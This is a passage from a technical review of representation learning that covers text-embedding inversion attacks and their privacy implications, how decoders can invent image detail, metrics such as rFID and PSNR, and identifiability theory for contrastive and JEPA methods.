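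Results improve when the encoder is used repeatedly to check each candidate text, so poor output from the first-guess decoder alone does not show that the wording is gone. Morris and colleagues assume that two different texts almost never have exactly the same embedding, so a perfect match would identify the original. A close match is not enough. After beam search, the average similarity was 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) in all three rows of the table, but the share of exact recoveries ranged from 92 to 8 per cent.

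Clinical notes are a good test of whether the language model is filling in likely words by itself. The researchers who prepared the notes had replaced the patients' details with invented names, and an invented full name is hard to guess from general knowledge of language. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of these names from GTR embeddings, compared with 11 per cent for the first guess alone, and reproduced 26 per cent of the notes exactly. Some errors were small but important, such as the surname "Arpson" in place of "Arntson".

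GTR's embedding has plenty of room for this information. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 15 bits, so 32 tokens take at most 480 bits, while 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each take up 12,288 bits. A contrastive loss with 256 candidates can guarantee only 8 bits, but the exact recoveries show that an encoder may keep far more than its loss guarantees.

Some of this extra information lies in very small differences between embeddings. When Morris and colleagues added random noise at a level of 0.01 to each number in the embeddings, search quality fell by about 2 per cent, but Vec2Text's score for matching word sequences dropped to 13 per cent of its original value. The noisy embeddings kept enough of the general meaning for search, but the wording was much harder to recover from them.

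*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments with the same setup. On GTR, a single correction gave a word-sequence score of 49.4, compared with 50.7 in the original study. Researchers have also used Vec2Text to explain search systems. *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (2024) uses it to turn a conversation's embedding into readable text, so people can see what the system is searching for.

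### Unfamiliar encoders and longer texts

Vec2Text must be trained on millions of passages and their embeddings for each new encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSInvert, which avoids this. A general language model proposes next words, and a search keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. ZSInvert then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. Finally, a correction model predicts the original text from several attempts. This model was trained on attempts to invert one encoder, Contriever, but also improved results for three others.

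ZSInvert recovered the content of a passage better than its wording. On 32-token passages, word overlap with the original was 50 to 60 out of 100 for all four encoders. Vec2Text scored 99 on GTR with 50 corrections and beam search, though on different passages. Adding noise at the 0.01 level largely prevented Vec2Text from recovering text, but ZSInvert still worked, probably because ZSInvert depends less on tiny differences in the embedding.

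The correction model brought the words closer to the original but moved the embedding further from the target. For GTR, word overlap rose from 32 to 54 while embedding similarity fell from 94 to 87 out of 100. The correction model never receives the target embedding. It has learned to predict the original words from a set of imperfect attempts, so part of the improvement comes from its training.

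Zhang and colleagues also inverted embeddings of emails from the energy company Enron. A language model classified more than 80 per cent of the results as leaking information about the original email. This test was lenient, because any leaked information counted.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, with up to five correction steps and no beam search over whole texts. The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered the exact text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, for 800 texts of each kind.

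| Encoder | General instructions | Instructions about health |
|---|---|---|
| GTR | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Short pieces of program code had the lowest recovery rates. The health instructions may have been easier because many follow set patterns, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease. In that case, patterns the language model had already learned would account for part of the result. Elaasar and Lopes did not isolate this effect, and they trained each inversion model only once.

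The figures for GTR are far below the 92 per cent that Morris and colleagues reported. The texts and training data differed, and Elaasar and Lopes used a much weaker search. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a lack of information in the representation, and another method could rank the encoders differently.

Longer texts are harder to recover. On 15 datasets that Vec2Text was not trained on, word overlap fell from 98.6 out of 100 for questions of about 16 tokens to 51.5 for news articles cut off at 128 tokens. The datasets also differ in subject and style, but with longer texts, an embedding of the same size has to hold more information, and there are many more possible texts to search.

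The limit changes when the code grows with the document. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, studied a search system that stores each scanned page as about a thousand vectors, one for every small patch. Each vector has 320 numbers, so the code for a page has roughly 320,000. They trained a generator, similar to a diffusion model, to redraw a page from its vectors, using about 683,000 public pages. They avoided a decoder trained on squared pixel error because it would blur any uncertain letters.

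On 2,000 pages from other sources, a text-recognition program could read 47 per cent of the original words in the redrawn pages. It also recovered 45 per cent of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, which are more likely to be sensitive. When Liu and colleagues used the redrawn pages as search queries, the original came first among 19,252 pages in 98.4 per cent of cases. But the encoder builds on a model that had already learned to read documents, so it is not a pure example of training without reconstruction.

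Liu and colleagues ran two checks to see what the generator adds from its training. In the first, the generator drew pages without any vectors. In the second, they skipped the generator and returned the training page with the most similar code, which measures how many words one could recover from common layouts and vocabulary. They also scored the redrawn pages with a different encoder from the one that produced the vectors, a safeguard that would have helped in the SigLIP comparison.

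Storing a page's vectors in random order cut word recovery to about 8 per cent, and the original page then came first in only 3.8 per cent of searches. But each vector still contained traces of its position, and after a trained network restored the order, the original came first in 93.5 per cent of searches. Merging similar vectors also cut word recovery to about 8 per cent, and Liu and colleagues found no way to counter it.

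With a second encoder, searches using pages redrawn by the same method ranked the original page first 70.2 per cent of the time, but the redrawn pages recovered fewer of the original's words than the most similar training page did. The redrawn pages were often distinctive enough to identify a document without reproducing its text.

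## When a post-hoc decoder invents what it shows

A post-hoc decoder can produce a sharp, realistic picture from a code that holds only part of the information in the original photograph, and nothing in the picture shows which details the decoder added. Some of the most convincing examples come from research on image generation, where Zheng and colleagues froze encoders such as DINOv2, trained a large decoder on the codes of each, and called the pairs representation autoencoders. On one common measure, their reconstructions score better than those of SD-VAE, whose encoder and decoder were trained together, but on another they score far worse.

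### How a picture can look right and be wrong

The frozen encoders do better on rFID. To compute it, researchers pass all the originals and all the reconstructions through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record a list of features for each picture. They summarise each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its features, and measure the distance between the two summaries:

rFID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

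On ImageNet's validation photographs, the decoders scored 0.49 for DINOv2-B, 0.53 for SigLIP2-B and 0.16 for the masked autoencoder MAE-B, compared with 0.62 for SD-VAE (lower is better). Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the common belief that encoders trained for recognition are unsuitable for reconstruction.

rFID compares reconstructions and originals as sets, not image by image. Suppose one dog has a blue collar and another has a red one, and a decoder swaps the colours. Both reconstructions are wrong, but rFID hardly changes because the set still contains one collar of each colour.

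PSNR compares each picture with its original pixel by pixel. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

A typical error of 0.1 per pixel (the root of the mean squared error) gives a PSNR of 20 decibels (dB), and halving the error adds about 6 dB. *DecQ* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores. Its method, also called DecQ, keeps DINOv2 frozen and adds eight vectors that collect detail from DINOv2's earlier layers. The third column of the table converts PSNR into a typical error.

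| Encoder | PSNR | Typical pixel error | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, frozen | 19.13 dB | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| DINOv2-B, frozen, with DecQ's eight vectors | 22.76 dB | 0.073 | 0.47 |
| SD-VAE | 26.90 dB | 0.045 | 0.61 |
| DINOv2-B, trained further along with the decoder | 33.83 dB | 0.020 | 0.15 |

On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the frozen encoder's pictures are off by about 28 levels and SD-VAE's by about 12. The squared error is six times as large. Not all of this error is visible. If a decoder draws every blade of grass one pixel too far to the left, the pixel error is large but the lawn still looks right. Wang and colleagues also show reconstructions with more visible faults, including shifted colours and missing texture.

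They also give the frozen DINOv2-B an rFID of 0.69 instead of 0.49, which puts it behind SD-VAE. Zheng and colleagues later trained their decoder on codes with added noise, so that it would tolerate the imperfect codes that an image generator produces, and this raised its rFID to 0.57. Wang and colleagues add noise too, and a version they retrained themselves scored 0.67. The added noise therefore explains less than half of the gap, and the cause of the rest is unclear. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the original method at 0.60. These rFID values vary too much to show whether the frozen DINOv2-B or SD-VAE is better. The PSNR values for the frozen encoder agree much more closely, at 18.93, 19.13 and 19.61 dB.

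The decoder's loss has three terms, which help to explain why its pictures look better than you would expect from their pixel error. The first is the absolute pixel error. The second, LPIPS, compares the features that a pretrained network computes for the original and the reconstruction. The third is adversarial. Another network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and the decoder learns to produce reconstructions that this network classifies as real.

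Suppose a pixel on the dog's collar is 0.2 in half of the originals that share a code and 0.6 in the other half. A decoder that always outputs 0.4 has an absolute error of 0.2 every time. One that always outputs 0.6 is exactly right half the time and off by 0.4 otherwise, so its average error is also 0.2. Because the pixel term is the same for both, the adversarial term can push the decoder towards a definite colour, which looks more natural than a muddy average. Guessing 0.6 doubles the mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.08 and so lowers PSNR by 3 dB, which means that a low PSNR can come partly from the guesses that make a picture look sharp.

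### Is there room for the missing detail?

DINOv2-B's code has enough room for the missing detail. For a 256 by 256 photograph, it consists of 256 vectors, which together contain as many numbers as the photograph. SD-VAE's code is 48 times smaller, yet images decoded from it have a sixth of the squared error, because SD-VAE was trained to reconstruct pixels.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained DINOv2-B along with the decoder, the typical error fell to 0.02, so the architecture can preserve nearly all of the photograph. The extra training also changed the code in other ways. An image generator trained on the new codes produced much worse pictures than one trained on the frozen encoder's codes. Their distance from real photographs was 57.8 instead of 6.05, on a scale like that of rFID.

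Some detail never reaches the frozen encoder. Zheng and colleagues shrink each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels for DINOv2, and the decoder then draws a 256 by 256 picture. They also used a decoder that draws 512 by 512 pictures from the 256 vectors normally used for a 256 by 256 picture. Its rFID was 0.97, compared with 0.53 when the encoder processed the photograph at full size and output 1,024 vectors. If a dog's whisker is too fine to survive the shrinking, the decoder has to draw it from what it learned about dogs, yet the score remains low.

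Enlarging the decoder also lowered rFID, from 0.58 to 0.49, with the DINOv2-B code held fixed. Enlarging the encoder made little difference, with scores of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52 for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2. Zheng and colleagues infer that even the small encoder preserves enough detail. But the scores would also be similar if the decoder supplied most of what lowers rFID.

### What earlier layers still hold

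The decoders that Zheng and colleagues trained read only the encoder's last layer. Singh and colleagues instead sum the outputs of the last K layers of a frozen 24-layer DINOv3-L. The sum is the same size as a single layer's output and adds no weights to the encoder. They trained a new decoder for each K. PSNR rose from 19.4 dB with two layers to 23.3 dB with eight. With 23 layers, it reached 27.0 dB, about the same as SD-VAE, and rFID fell to 0.18.

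An encoder trained without a reconstruction loss can therefore hold much of the pixel detail in its earlier layers, even if a decoder can't recover it from the last one. Singh and colleagues also mixed the layers with a fixed random matrix instead of adding them. With eight layers, this gave 23.4 dB, so the gain does not depend on a carefully chosen combination.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their eight extra vectors. PSNR was 23.5 dB when the vectors drew on the first four layers of DINOv2-B and 20.7 dB with the last four. In selected examples, photographs with similar extra vectors tended to share colours, whereas those with similar ordinary codes tended to show the same kind of object.

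If a picture decoded from the last layer shows the dog's collar in the wrong colour, the correct colour may still be present a few layers earlier. A claim about what an encoder keeps therefore has to specify which layer it refers to.

A higher PSNR does not show how much of the improvement comes from the code. Singh and colleagues raised PSNR from 27.0 to 29.1 dB by training the decoder for the 23-layer code on additional images, with the encoder still frozen. The decoder may have learned to extract detail it had missed, or it may have become better at guessing detail that the code does not contain.

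Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, changed only the decoder's training. They kept the 23-layer code, which they compute as an average instead of a sum, and trained a new decoder on averages of randomly chosen layers. On the full code, the new decoder's PSNR was slightly better than the standard decoder's (27.5 dB vs. 27.0 dB), but its rFID was worse (0.42 vs. 0.18). Both decoders used the same code, so neither score measures the code alone.

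The experiment also shows that a decoder can miss information that its input contains. Leaving one of the early layers out of the average reduced the standard decoder's reconstruction quality by up to 3 dB, but the new decoder's by less than 0.5 dB. When the average contained only one intermediate layer, the standard decoder's picture lost its spatial structure, while the new decoder still produced a coherent one. The information was therefore still present, and the standard decoder had failed because the mixture was unfamiliar.

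Du and colleagues also analyse how a decoder D responds to small changes in a code. If the code z changes by a small amount δ, the squared change in the picture is approximately

‖D(z + δ) − D(z)‖² ≈ δᵀJᵀJδ

where the matrix J gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. In one of their toy examples, the decoder stretches one direction eightfold. A change of 0.1 in that direction moves the output by 0.8, and the same change in an unstretched direction moves it by 0.1. When a researcher edits a code and decodes it, a dramatic change in the picture may therefore come from a tiny change in the code, and a large change in the code may hardly show.

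### The attribution problem

To limit the attribution problem, the difficulty of telling an encoder's contribution from its readout's, Liu used a probe with very little knowledge of its own. It replaces each V-JEPA 2 code vector z with the number of the nearest of eight learned prototypes e₁ to e₈:

s = the k for which ‖z − e_k‖ is smallest

Liu compared how often each symbol occurred in videos of paired actions, which differed in the angle of the grasp, the shape of the object or the timing of the movement. If the symbols held no information about the difference, each would occur equally often in both actions.

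The frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons (p < 0.0001), but the effects were small. The mutual information between symbol and action was 0.036 to 0.117 bits. A readout can provide at most one bit about which of two equally common actions a video shows, so these results are 4 to 12 per cent of the maximum. Liu's comparison with the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry gives 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, which is too harsh. A yes-or-no signal that is right about 61 to 70 per cent of the time carries the same amount of information. Liu also reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between distributions, of up to 0.342. This is probably the same result on a different scale, since its square is 0.117.

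Liu concludes that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions through a shared core, with gradual differences instead of sharp boundaries. But the probe could explain the small effects. It used only five of its eight symbols, and replacing a long vector with one of five symbols discards nearly everything in it. A symbol cannot contain more information about the action than the code it came from, so the code holds at least as much as the measured values, and possibly more. V-JEPA 2 reaches 77.3 per cent accuracy on Something-Something v2, a standard test of recognising actions in video. That would be impossible if its codes held as little information about actions as these symbols do.

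Liu says that any structure in the symbols is "attributable entirely to V-JEPA 2's pre-trained representations". The frozen encoder and the lack of labels support part of this claim, because any link between symbols and actions has to pass through the codes. But that link may not come from what V-JEPA 2 learned. If most videos of one action show a bright lawn and most videos of the other show a dark kitchen, even an untrained encoder would probably give them different codes. Liu's baseline can't rule this out because it is random noise, which has no connection to the videos. Liu acknowledges that the actions are only stand-ins for physical properties, and leaves changing those properties directly to later work.

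The symbol probe adds very little knowledge of its own, but it also reveals too little about a code to show, for example, whether the code records the colour of a dog's collar. A large image decoder can show a collar, but the researcher then has to find out whether its colour came from the code or from the decoder.

### Controls for a readout

Several checks can help, but each misses some errors.

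| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draw several pictures from the same code | details that the decoder fills in differently each time | a guess that it makes every time, such as grass under outdoor dogs |
| Encode the picture again and compare the codes | a decoder that ignores or misreads the code | invented details that the encoder does not record |
| Repeat the readout with an untrained encoder | information that gets through without any learning | guesses, since both decoders can make them |
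| Use inputs unlike the decoder's training data | guesses based on what is usual | whether a failure comes from the code or the decoder |

Repeated sampling requires a generator that starts from random noise, such as RCDM. The decoders in representation autoencoders return only one picture per code. Researchers could instead train several decoders from different starting weights and compare their pictures, although decoders trained on the same photographs will probably share many biases.

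Encoding the reconstruction again cannot catch the inventions that matter most here, which are the details the decoder has to fill in because the encoder does not record them. A reconstruction can differ from the original in these details and still have exactly the same code. For example, if the encoder does not record collar colours, a reconstruction that shows a blue collar in place of a red one passes the check.

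A correct picture can also fail the check if something has altered the code. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the codes of 64 photographs and searched for images that matched the noisy codes. They avoided generators trained on other images, so the search could not fill in details learned from those images. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, the search recovered the originals closely even when the noisy codes had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original codes. The same layers of DINOv2 showed a similar pattern. Many different codes can therefore lead to the same picture, and encoding that picture again may not return the code it came from.

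Onoo and colleagues propose that a code represents whatever a given readout recovers from it, regardless of which input produced the code. To exclude useless readouts, they require a readout to be correct for at least two inputs with different content. A decoder that always draws the same dog fails this test, but one that puts grass under every outdoor dog can pass. If it draws a lawn under a dog on a beach, then by their definition the code misrepresents the scene, even if the code contains no information about the ground and the decoder made the mistake. The definition works well for studying what a readout can recover, but not for determining whether an error comes from the code or the decoder.

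An untrained encoder is a useful baseline because random weights can preserve much of the information in the input. In the speech experiments with Contrastive Predictive Coding, a linear probe did almost as well on an untrained network as on one trained to predict two steps ahead. The baseline could also be high for an image encoder whose code has as many numbers as the photograph. If a decoder can recover the lawn's colour equally well from trained and untrained encoders, the colour is in the code, but the decoded picture is not evidence that training put it there.

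The choice of test images matters too. Zheng and colleagues trained most of their decoders on ImageNet and tested them on other ImageNet photographs, where a decoder's guess based on typical dogs and lawns will often be right. A purple lawn would better test whether the code records colour. Printed text is also a useful test, because a decoder can't guess an unfamiliar street name from the look of the street. In examples from Wang and colleagues, the frozen DINOv2 code gave less accurate text than the same code with the eight extra vectors.

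When a decoder fails on unfamiliar images, training a new one on such images can show whether the first decoder was the problem, as it did with Bordes and colleagues' street maps. If the new decoder also fails, the code probably lacks the detail, though a better decoder might still recover it.

### Does a built-in decoder avoid the problem?

A decoder trained together with its encoder can also invent details. Zheng and colleagues took their combination of pixel, feature and adversarial losses from common practice with VAEs, so VAE decoders trained with these losses are also rewarded for drawing a plausible collar rather than a blurred one. In a more extreme case, Alemi and colleagues' VAE, whose code held almost no information, drew a convincing 3 when given an 8.

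Training the encoder and decoder together helps because the reconstruction error also changes the encoder, which can learn to record details that the decoder would otherwise get wrong. A detail missing from the picture is then better evidence that the code lacks it than it would be with a post-hoc decoder. In a VAE, the decoder also trains on random draws around each code, so it learns to decode slightly altered codes. Du and colleagues point out that freezing the encoder breaks this connection between encoder and decoder. A post-hoc decoder trained only on exact codes may decode an edited one poorly, although adding noise during training reduces this problem.

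Researchers can get some of these advantages by continuing to train a finished encoder together with its new decoder, as Wang and colleagues did in one comparison. But the pictures then show what the altered encoder keeps, which may differ greatly from what the original kept.

Even a perfectly accurate picture shows only what a code contains, not what a later network does with it. The 23-layer code of Singh and colleagues holds much more recoverable pixel detail than the last layer alone, but the extra detail did not help a linear classifier, which was right about equally often with either (85.2 and 85.4 per cent). To find out whether a classifier uses the colour of the lawn, a researcher has to change the colour in the code, leave the rest as it is, and check whether the classifier's output changes. A researcher could run such a test with the matrix that Allakhverdov and colleagues found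 for swapping red and blue in SigLIP 2's codes.

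## Which underlying factors each kind of training can recover

Suppose a program draws pictures of a dog from two numbers, the dog's size and the picture's brightness, and an encoder learns from the finished pictures. These two underlying factors are identifiable if ideal training would have to recover them, up to a stated ambiguity such as their order or sign. A person can read a code that stores size in one dimension and brightness in another. Identifiability theory describes when training leads to such meaningful dimensions, which having a decoder does not guarantee.

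### Why a decoder does not fix the axes

Measure both factors from their averages, in units of their typical spread. A large dog at average brightness then has the code (1, 0). Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u = (size + brightness) / √2

v = (brightness − size) / √2

The large dog's code becomes (0.71, −0.71). If the decoder first rotates the code back, it gets (1, 0) again and draws the same picture. The reconstruction error stays the same for every picture, but each axis now mixes both factors. Raising u by 1 makes the dog 0.71 units larger and the picture 0.71 units brighter.

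A VAE's prior does not prevent this mixing, because rotating a normal distribution with the same spread in every dimension doesn't change it. The rotated code has exactly the same loss unless the encoder stores the two factors with different precision. In that case, rotation can change the KL term, as in Burgess and colleagues' explanation of β-VAE.

### What single images leave open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not limited to rotations or round distributions. Take any two or more independent factors z that have a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every number in f(z) depends on every number in z:

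∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

If two independent factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, one way to mix them is to reshape each into a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert each result back to an even spread between 0 and 1. A program that generates pictures from the mixed numbers can produce the same pictures, in the same proportions, as one that uses the original factors. It is therefore impossible to tell from the pictures alone which numbers are the true factors, and a code that matches one set will mix the numbers in the other. This limit applies to any method that learns only from single unlabelled images, whether or not it has a decoder.

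The theorem allows a method to work if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images. They used six VAE variants, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, with six regularisation strengths per variant and 50 random starts per strength. They compared the codes with the known factors using six disentanglement scores. On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in these scores. Variant and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random start accounted for the rest.

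A researcher without labels also has no good way to pick out the successful runs. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues then reused settings that had scored well elsewhere and counted how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model. This happened 80.7 per cent of the time with the same dataset and score, 59.3 per cent when only the dataset differed, and 54.9 per cent, barely above chance, when both differed. So although people in the slider study could use some VAE dimensions, another training run of the same method might not produce usable ones.

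### How pairs help

Contrastive methods learn from pairs of related inputs, which contain information that single images lack. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, worked out when this is enough to recover the factors. Their main theorem assumes that:

- different factors always produce different images;
- the factors are points spread evenly over a sphere;
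- the probability that z has the partner z̃ is proportional to exp(κ zᵀz̃), so that nearby points are the most likely partners, and a larger κ keeps them closer together;
- the encoder's codes lie on a sphere of the same dimension, and the encoder is flexible enough to minimise InfoNCE with unlimited negatives.

Under these conditions, the code is the true factors multiplied by a constant and rotated or mirrored. The proof starts from the fact that, with unlimited negatives, InfoNCE measures how well the codes predict which points are likely partners. The loss is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities, which requires the codes to reproduce all distances between the factors up to a common scale. Once those distances are fixed, the layout can only be rotated or mirrored.

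This still allows the 45-degree rotation. To rule it out, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the straight-line distance with one that depends on the axes, such as the sum of the absolute changes. If the dog's size changes by 1 and nothing else changes, this sum is 1. In the rotated code, u and v both change by 0.71, so the sum is 1.41 and the loss can distinguish the two codes. For factors spread evenly over a box, this version recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale. But the factors must change within each training pair in the way the loss assumes, often with a large change in one factor and little in the others.

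Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on pedestrian outlines from driving videos, using nearby frames as pairs. They compared their contrastive encoders with SlowVAE, which also learns from pairs but has a decoder. The score is the average correlation between each factor and its matching code dimension, with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Assumed change between frames | 0.05 seconds apart | 0.15 seconds apart |
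|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | mostly in a few factors | 66.1 | 79.6 |
| Contrastive | mostly in a few factors | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Contrastive | no preferred axes | 58.3 | 60.2 |

When frames are 0.15 seconds apart, SlowVAE and the contrastive encoder with the same assumption perform equally well, while a contrastive encoder with the wrong assumption scores 19 points lower. The model's assumption about pairs of frames therefore matters more here than whether it has a decoder. SlowVAE does worse when the frames are very close together, and Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that its decoder is too limited.

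They also created 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of an object under a coloured spotlight, with ten known factors such as position, rotation and colour. The next table also reports R², the share of the factors' variance that a linear readout from the whole code explains.

| How the pairs were made | Space of possible codes | R² | Match of single dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| small changes in the true factors | box | 96.7% | 98.3 |
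| small changes in the true factors | unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9 |
| small changes in the true factors | sphere | 65.7% | 42.4 |
| ordinary image augmentations | sphere | 45.5% | 46.3 |

The first two rows show that a linear probe reveals little about single dimensions. Both codes give almost the same R², but only the code confined to a box, which is the shape of the true factor space, has dimensions that match the factors.

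The last row is closest to ordinary practice and has by far the lowest R². Augmentations explain only part of the drop from 96.7 per cent, because a spherical code already lowers R² to 65.7 per cent. For the first three rows, Zimmermann and colleagues chose the pairs using the true factors, which nobody has for photographs.

### What altered copies isolate

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, ask for less than the recovery of every factor. Like Bizeul and colleagues, they divide the factors into content, which both copies share, and style, which may differ. The factors may depend on one another, and content may influence style. Their theorem for encoders without a decoder uses the loss

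loss = E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x))

where x and x̃ are the two copies. The entropy H is highest when the codes spread evenly over the available space. With many negatives, InfoNCE approximates this loss.

The first term is zero only if the code leaves out the style. The entropy term then favours keeping all the content, because dropping some would make the codes less spread out. If the code has as many dimensions as there are content factors, the optimal code contains all the content and no style.

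von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block-identifiability. It does not separate the factors within the block, so if a dog's size and pose are both content, a dimension could store size + pose³ instead of size. They prove the same guarantee for a generative model trained on pairs, which does produce images. Such a model has the disadvantage that it must fit the full distribution of image pairs, which is hard for complex images.

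In simulations with five content and five style factors, a nonlinear readout recovered the content almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Its R² for style was 0.07 or less when all the factors were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content and the factors within each group were correlated. A probe can therefore predict a style factor that the code does not store separately. For example, if the code stores that a dog is a husky, a probe can use this to predict that the dog is probably standing on snow.

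To test real augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues extended 3DIdent to seven kinds of object. The table shows how well they could predict three properties from the codes. They used a linear classifier for the object's class and nonlinear readouts for the other two.

| Augmentation | Class (accuracy) | Object's position (R²) | Background colour (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour changes | 42% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
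| small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| both | 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Cropping and recolouring don't change an object's class, such as hare or horse, so according to the theorem the class should be recoverable in every row. With small crops alone, accuracy in predicting the class was only 14 per cent, about what guessing among seven classes would give. The encoder could match the crops by background colour, and it recorded little else. Adding colour changes removed this shortcut. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the underlying factors and rendered new images instead of altering finished ones, the class was always recoverable.

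### Where the assumptions fail

Real photographs violate several of these assumptions. Both theorems assume that an image determines all its factors, but a photograph of a dog behind a lorry may not show the dog's size. The number of factors is also unknown. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a code with too few dimensions for the content stored only part of it, in mixed form, while a code with too many used the spare dimensions for style.

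Augmentations often change several factors together, so the copies do not show which factors can vary independently. They can also create images that no combination of the original factors would produce, such as a rendered scene with colours outside its normal range. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that the proofs assume continuous factors, although an object's class is discrete. They also note that the proofs describe the best possible solution with unlimited data, which ordinary training may never reach.

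The theorems also apply only to the code that the loss compares, which in a system with a projector is the projector's output. The theorem on content and style therefore does not conflict with Bordes and colleagues' finding that backbones keep background colours.

### An application to brain recordings

In neuroscience, researchers can choose pairs using measurements made during the experiment, such as an animal's behaviour. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) presents CEBRA, a method that turns recordings of many neurons into short codes. CEBRA can learn from time alone, or use behaviour to decide which moments should have similar codes. For example, if a rat runs along a track, two moments at nearly the same place could form a pair.

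*BRAID* (2025), which compares CEBRA with other models of neural activity, notes that CEBRA learns no decoder for behaviour or neural activity. To read its codes, researchers fit a k-nearest-neighbour regression afterwards. The regression finds the recorded moments whose codes are most similar to a new code and averages what the animal was doing at those moments.

Nobody knows the true factors behind a brain recording, so researchers cannot calculate the scores used for 3DIdent. They can instead check whether the codes are consistent across animals. If training recovers the same factors from two animals, up to a linear change, a linear map should turn one animal's codes into the other's. Schneider and colleagues designed CEBRA to give consistent codes, but the check needs only codes, so researchers can also apply it to a VAE trained on the same recordings.

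Consistency is weaker evidence than a match with known factors, particularly when behaviour determines the training pairs. If training groups both rats' recordings by position on the track, both sets of codes will tend to be arranged by position, even if position is only a small part of what the neurons represent. Training on time alone would remove this source of agreement.

### Results for JEPA losses

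A plain JEPA loss leaves more freedom than a rotation, since *Social-JEPA* showed that prediction can stay perfect under any invertible linear mixing of the codes. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) present what they call the first identifiability result for JEPAs. LeJEPA has no separate predictor. It brings the codes of related inputs together and uses a second loss term to give the codes a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

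The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed factors, as many code dimensions as factors, and pairs that follow

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is new random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. Suppose ρ is 0.9. A dimension that stores the dog's size has a correlation of 0.9 between views, while one that stores a standardised version of its square has a correlation of only 0.81. With each dimension's variance fixed at 1, the expected squared difference between views is 0.20 for size and 0.38 for the square. Higher powers do worse still, so the lowest loss requires a linear code. But (size + brightness)/√2 also has a correlation of 0.9, and the result therefore holds only up to a rotation or reflection.

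Klindt and colleagues also prove that among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, the linear guarantee holds only if the factors are normal. They tested how much this matters on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. With normally distributed joint angles and ρ = 0.99, the angles and the code predicted each other linearly with an R² of 0.95. With movements from a robot that had learned a task, the code was no longer just a rotated copy of the angles, which never explained more than half of its variance. The code still held much of the information about the angles, and predicting them from it reached R² values of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two joints when the paired frames were eight apart.

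The robot's movements broke several assumptions at once, so this test cannot show how much of the drop came from the shape of the distribution. A full turn also brings a joint back to the angle where it started. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to curved spaces such as spheres and, for a two-joint arm, the surface of a doughnut.

Other recent work tries to remove the remaining rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives a JEPA the actions that change the world and proves that, under further assumptions, the model recovers each factor separately, up to order and a one-to-one rescaling of each. Size and brightness, for example, would then end up in different dimensions. *SplitJEPA* (2026) aims to separate the factors that stay the same from those that vary. It shows that prediction alone does not determine this division, but that sufficiently varied pairs can.

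### Does the theory favour either family?

Theory gives neither family of methods an advantage in recovering meaningful dimensions. Neither can recover them from single images alone, but training on pairs can help both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the same guarantee with and without image generation, and SlowVAE matched the contrastive encoder when the frames were far enough apart. Most of the stronger results come from methods without a decoder, perhaps because a loss on codes is easier to analyse and these methods usually train on pairs. *DSReg* (2026), which aims to recover individual factors without reconstruction, argues that older techniques for recovering them do not carry over when reconstruction is removed. A decoder can therefore be part of a proof even though it does not determine the axes by itself.

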